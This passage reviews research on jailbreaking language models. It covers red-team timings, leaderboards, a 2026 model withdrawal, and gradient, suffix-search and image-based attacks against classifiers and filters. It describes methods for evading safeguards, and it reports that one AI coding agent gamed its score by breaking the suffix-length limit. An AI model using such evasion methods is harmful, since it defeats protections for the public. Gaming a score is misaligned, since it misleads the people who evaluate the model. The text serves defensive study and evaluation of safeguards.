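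FAR.AI uses the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a system must resist these known techniques and their combinations, using defences that other developers have already described and deployed. The launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the standard a floor and says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. Failing is more informative because it means an attacker can break the system with methods that competitors already stop.

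FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard as companies release them. In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results, which predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### How long experts take to break a system

The time skilled people need to break a system is a useful complement to FAR.AI's costs, because they adapt their attacks. The UK's AISI has studied more than 30 advanced models since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the latest edition, states that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

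The time needed to break some systems has risen. AISI compares tests for biological misuse on two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Two systems in the best-defended domain can't establish a general trend, and AISI found much less progress in other domains and at some other companies. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). The developer's effort on safeguards seems to matter much more.

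A later test suggests that some strong systems can still be jailbroken in several hours. In spring 2026 the institute's experts attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that this took about six hours.

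FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, about two months later, and none of its 1,500 combinations was universal. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in the meantime, and the two teams used different requests. But the results most likely show that a system can resist many static attacks and still fail within a day against experts who adapt their attacks.

### Developers' own tests

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. For the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 5.4% of offensive cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic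 had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 limits what a user can get from a blocked request. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers detect the tasks and Opus 4.8 handles them instead. An attacker has to evade the classifiers to get the stronger model's help.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra focus on the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had a perfect result in FAR.AI's comparison, but there it had classifiers to catch what the model missed, and the requests and attacks were different. If a classifier missed 5% of attacks independently of the model, Astra's higher refusal rate would cut the combined failure rate from about 2.1% to 0.4%. The gain could be much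 smaller if the classifier tended to miss the same attacks as the model.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This can reduce the inconvenience to ordinary users, provided the company identifies the right accounts. OpenAI checks each new model against jailbreaks from earlier tests and also runs new automated attacks, which are more informative.

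The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is Anthropic's own category, and the result doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks. Anthropic says the model's classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security authorities and covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models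 for everyone.

The cause was the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained the additional classifier described earlier. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

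The government considered the risk from the jailbreak serious enough to justify export controls. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In the company's later tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin, where requests are probably harmless.

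The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder tasks where Fable 5 is better than other models. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in getting the order lifted. It says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

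A separate finding made Fable 5's safeguards look less secure. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours it had obtained malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE initially linked this work to the US order, but Anthropic later attributed the order to the Amazon report. When access returned, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The Amazon jailbreak may have been minor even if experts were close to a more serious one.

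Part of the problem was that companies and governments had no shared scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure, based on the evidence Anthropic published.

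Security Affairs called the order the first US use of export controls to withdraw a commercial AI model over a non-universal jailbreak. Developers therefore need a plan for assessing a reported jailbreak, updating the safeguards and letting outsiders test the change. They may also need a way to restrict some users' access without shutting out everyone.

### What layers cannot protect

All these layers work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers and monitors, and can remove its refusals with inexpensive fine-tuning. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. AISI has seen only limited progress in defending open-weight models.

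Developers can defend a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, so that it never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open models for protein research, with little damage to their other abilities. But someone who has the missing data may be able to undo this protection by training the model further.

Layered defences on one commercial system also don't stop a user from moving to another. If all four models in FAR.AI's comparison can help with a task, an attacker can choose Grok and avoid the safeguards on Fable 5. The person in Talos' logs similarly switched to an uncensored model after several refusals. Strong safeguards on one system therefore matter most for tasks that less protected models can't yet do.

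That advantage is temporary, because other developers eventually build models with the same abilities. The UK institute calls the time until then an "adaptation buffer", during which people can fix vulnerable software and otherwise prepare for misuse. The buffer may be short for cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

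## Which lessons from images apply to language models

Jain and colleagues concluded in the Maryland study that language models are "appreciably different" from the classical problems of adversarial machine learning. Filtering and preprocessing had worked better than their record on images suggested, and adversarial training had worked worse. They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of searching text for adversarial prompts, and added that much better search methods would make the situation for language models more like that in computer vision.

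### Searching over pixels and over tokens

A gradient predicts how the loss will respond to a very small change in the input. An image attacker can make such a change, so the prediction holds, and then take another small step. A text attacker has to replace a whole token, which moves its embedding a long way at once. If $e_u$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ that of its replacement, the gradient predicts a change in the loss of

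$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_u)^\top \nabla_e L$$

This estimate can be badly wrong for a long jump. Suppose an embedding is a single number $x$, the loss is $(x-1)^2$, and the attacker starts at $x=0$, where the gradient is −2.

| Move | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small step to 0.01, as with a pixel | −0.02 | −0.0199 |
| Jump to a token at 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Jump to a token at 3 | −6 | +3 |

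The gradient favours the token at 3, although it makes the attack worse. With real embeddings, direction matters too. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the usual ranking mixes the length of a jump with its direction, so a long jump in a poor direction can outrank a short one in a good direction. The attacker therefore has to run the model on many candidates to find which ones help. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it but keeps this testing step.

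A longer suffix gives the attacker more to search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 32,000. At each step, a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single-token substitutions, of which GCG tests 512, or 0.08%. With 40 tokens, the same 512 tests cover 0.04%. Loosening the norm bound in an image attack does not create this problem, because one gradient covers every pixel and the larger region contains the smaller one.

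Being able to change more tokens can still help an attacker, because it also adds solutions. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* tested two older text attacks on problems with known solutions. The better one succeeded 11% of the time, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens.

Llama 2 was easy to attack by changing its embeddings directly instead of searching over tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, put no limit on the size of the change and made the model start agreeing to every harmful request in their test, after 8.8 gradient computations on average. That is close to the one to five that an image attack needs, while a suffix search runs each model about 256,000 times. Only someone who has the weights can change the embeddings, so the need to search over tokens does help the developer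 of a hosted chatbot.

### How far automated text attacks have come

That advantage lasts only as long as text search stays weak. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, with equal computation for each method, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and the best method, PAL, about 3. PAL only slightly changes how GCG samples candidates. Ranks don't show the size of an improvement, but GCG was still competitive three years after its publication.

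A version of PAL that uses random numbers instead of the gradient ranked about fifth, roughly level with GCG. PAL itself did significantly better, so the gradient helps, but an attacker can manage without it. The random version still needs the model's scores for possible tokens, which many commercial services don't reveal.

Changes outside the search made more difference. On Gemma 3 12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised each suffix for one harmful request and tested it on 100 others. Changing the loss function brought no consistent gain. Replacing the standard agreeing reply with a more realistic target answer raised the median score by more than half. A human-written template scored highest, and most of its success came from the template rather than the search.

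AI systems can now design search methods. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and a fixed amount of computation. In each round, the agent used the earlier results to write a new search algorithm, then ran it.

The best published attack got GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard classifier from OpenAI, to pass 47.5% of 40 harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction. The best algorithms from two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 75% and 80%. The agents also developed algorithms on three unrelated models, where the task was to make the models output random tokens. One of these algorithms succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning.

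The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas. One that started with only GCG and internet access did much worse than one with the full library. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game its score, for example by exceeding the permitted suffix length, but this did not help on new requests. Panfilov and colleagues say the results are not a large jump in jailbreak strength, and the algorithms need access to the target's weights. They also say the results are a lower bound on what such agents can do, which seems right because models stronger than Opus 4.6 have since come out. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which an agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps only the changes that raise its score.

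The answer to Jain and colleagues' question is therefore mixed. Attackers now get more out of the same computation, but text attacks still need a lot of it. Both 2026 comparisons allowed about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per attack on models of this size, roughly what one original GCG run takes. The heavy computation that Jain and colleagues emphasised has not protected simple filters as they hoped, since adapted searches got past the perplexity filter and an automated black-box attack beat two deployed classifiers.

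### People and algorithms

Simple programs are far better than people at finding the small pixel changes that fool an image classifier, but experts have often done better than programs at finding attacks on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that people use role-play, long conversations and persuasion, which are hard to express as a loss function. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite cases in which people got past most leading models of the time with simple rewording that automated attacks had not found.

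People can write jailbreaks by hand, so attackers may need neither the model's weights nor a graphics processor. This also makes testing harder, because a developer can rerun an image attack after every change to the model but can't automatically repeat a person's search for jailbreaks.

Humans' advantage over automated attacks is less clear than it was. Rando and colleagues base their claim that humans do better on a 2024 comparison. In a 2025 competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people beat an automated search, but hundreds of people competed against a single run. OpenAI's GPT-Red later broke far more test scenarios than human red-teamers did. Both results concern prompt injection. For jailbreaks, FAR.AI found that combinations chosen by an expert worked much more often than random ones, but random selection is a weak baseline.

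People were important in image research too. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best way to break an image defence was usually for a person to study it, adapt an attack to it and write a program to run the optimisation. AI agents are beginning to adapt attacks as well. Panfilov and colleagues cite a benchmark of 75 image defences in which the best agents broke 21% of the real defences and 75% of those written as exercises. A developer should therefore use both people and programs to test a defence, and can expect programs to take over more of the work.

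### Wrong labels and harmful answers

An image attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the wrong label, and the attacker can optimise for that directly. No formula defines a harmful answer, so an attack such as GCG can only optimise for a first line that agrees to the request. This indirect goal makes automated attacks less efficient, which helps the defender a little.

Weak defences are also harder to expose because judge models make mistakes. Rando and colleagues warn that if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can get a nearly perfect score without being effective.

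In image research, an attack that fails even with no limit on the changes to the image is a sign that the test is flawed. Schwinn and colleagues say this check doesn't carry over directly to language models, because text attacks usually have no such limit and often fail anyway. They suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists and can see whether the attack method finds one.

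In another way, the defender's goal is easier with language models. An image classifier must recognise guacamole in a photograph of guacamole but never in a photograph of a cat, whereas a chatbot can never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

That objection is serious, but the evidence since 2023 supports part of the argument. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that text gives defenders options they lacked with images, such as checking the model's answer, and point to strong early results from classifiers. Participants in bug bounties needed many hours to break later classifiers. The poor record of image detectors is therefore a bad predictor of how well content classifiers work, but it is still a good reason to test those classifiers against attackers who adapt.

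### Models that accept images

Many language models now accept images as well as text. An encoder turns the image into numbers that the language model processes much like token embeddings, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients back to the pixels.

In 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* compared text and image attacks on small open models. The text attacks of the time made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of attempts. Altered images succeeded in every attempt on four versions of three image-reading models, within 500 gradient steps. Eliciting a toxic phrase is a modest goal for an attack, but the models were supposed to avoid producing one.

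Keeping the language model's weights secret may not prevent such attacks. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) needed access only to the image encoder, which is often open source. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) optimised a single picture to work with many requests. This picture succeeded up to 93% of the time on some models, and pictures optimised on several models also worked on others.

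Image inputs help the attacker because pixel values are continuous, which makes an adversarial image easier to search for than adversarial text. The attacker also doesn't have to keep the change to the image within a norm bound, since a picture uploaded to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need to look normal. A perplexity filter or paraphraser that handles only text will miss the attack.

In the 2026 tests on web agents described earlier, JPEG compression and the screenshot detector SnapGuard both gave little protection against attackers who adapted to them, though the attacks on SnapGuard used misleading pop-ups rather than subtle changes to pixels. Both tests concern attacks on an agent's user, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

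Two other defences, output classifiers and adversarial training, have better prospects in principle. A classifier that checks the model's answer doesn't depend on whether a picture or a sentence produced that answer. Adversarial training on pictures avoids the slow search over tokens because a few gradient steps can produce each attack. As usual, though, it would probably protect best against the kind of change used in training.

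### Where researchers disagree

In their first abstract, Jain and colleagues called the success of filtering and preprocessing surprising and "a first indication" that the strengths of these defences may differ between text and images. In the revised abstract, which has held up better, they emphasise that text search is weak and takes a lot of compute, and they leave open whether better search methods would remove the difference.

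Nasr and colleagues agree with Jain and colleagues that searching for attacks is harder on text, but they object to treating a failed search as evidence of a good defence. They call gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend other methods. They also say that jailbreaks and prompt injections are instances of the same problems that researchers have studied for a decade, and that the evaluation of defences has become "strictly worse".

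Schwinn and colleagues had warned of this in October 2023, using erase-and-check as their example. Its certificate assumes that the prompt contains a request the filter would recognise as harmful. They replaced the harmful words with vague ones and used an optimised suffix to steer the model back to the forbidden topic. The filter flagged neither the reworded request nor the suffix. They gave only one example, and the visible part of the model's answer was not clearly useful, so the result shows that the assumption can fail but not how often an attacker could exploit this.

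Outsiders had broken many image defences, but in February 2025 Schwinn and colleagues thought the same was unlikely to happen to language-model defences because the attacks were too expensive. That prediction failed eight months later, when Nasr and colleagues broke 12 of them. However, their team included researchers from three leading AI companies, so cost may still deter most university groups.

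Whether the field is making progress depends partly on the standard a defense has to meet. In the 2026 version of their paper, titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. The UK institute's results fit both statements, since its experts needed far longer to break a newer system but still broke it. The extra time is progress for a company trying to deter ordinary attackers, but it is much less reassuring for one that can't tolerate a single failure.

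The researchers also differ on what to study and how. Jain and colleagues think that small norm bounds and attackers with full access are no longer useful as the standard test. They think a defence that fails this test can still be worth studying on text, where researchers have more to learn, especially if real attackers can't see the defence's key parts. Rando and colleagues worry that secrecy and complexity stop outsiders from testing a system properly. They would accept loosely defined harms in a study that demonstrates a danger in a real product, but want scientific work to concentrate on narrow problems with exact definitions, like those that norm bounds once provided.

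Schwinn and colleagues similarly propose testing whether an attack produces a slur, which a program can detect easily, instead of whether an answer is harmful. They also want fixed open models and shared leaderboards. They acknowledge that a defence could do well on the simple problem and fail in real use, as some image defences did when attackers changed colours or added stickers instead of making small pixel changes.

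Based on results from 2026, narrow tests seem to be a good way to compare search methods. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, the ranking by loss closely matched the ranking by jailbreak success (correlation 0.90). The algorithms that Panfilov and colleagues' agents developed on random tokens also worked in a realistic prompt injection test. However, narrow tests are a poor way to judge a whole chatbot, because they would miss the handwritten template that did better than any change to the search.
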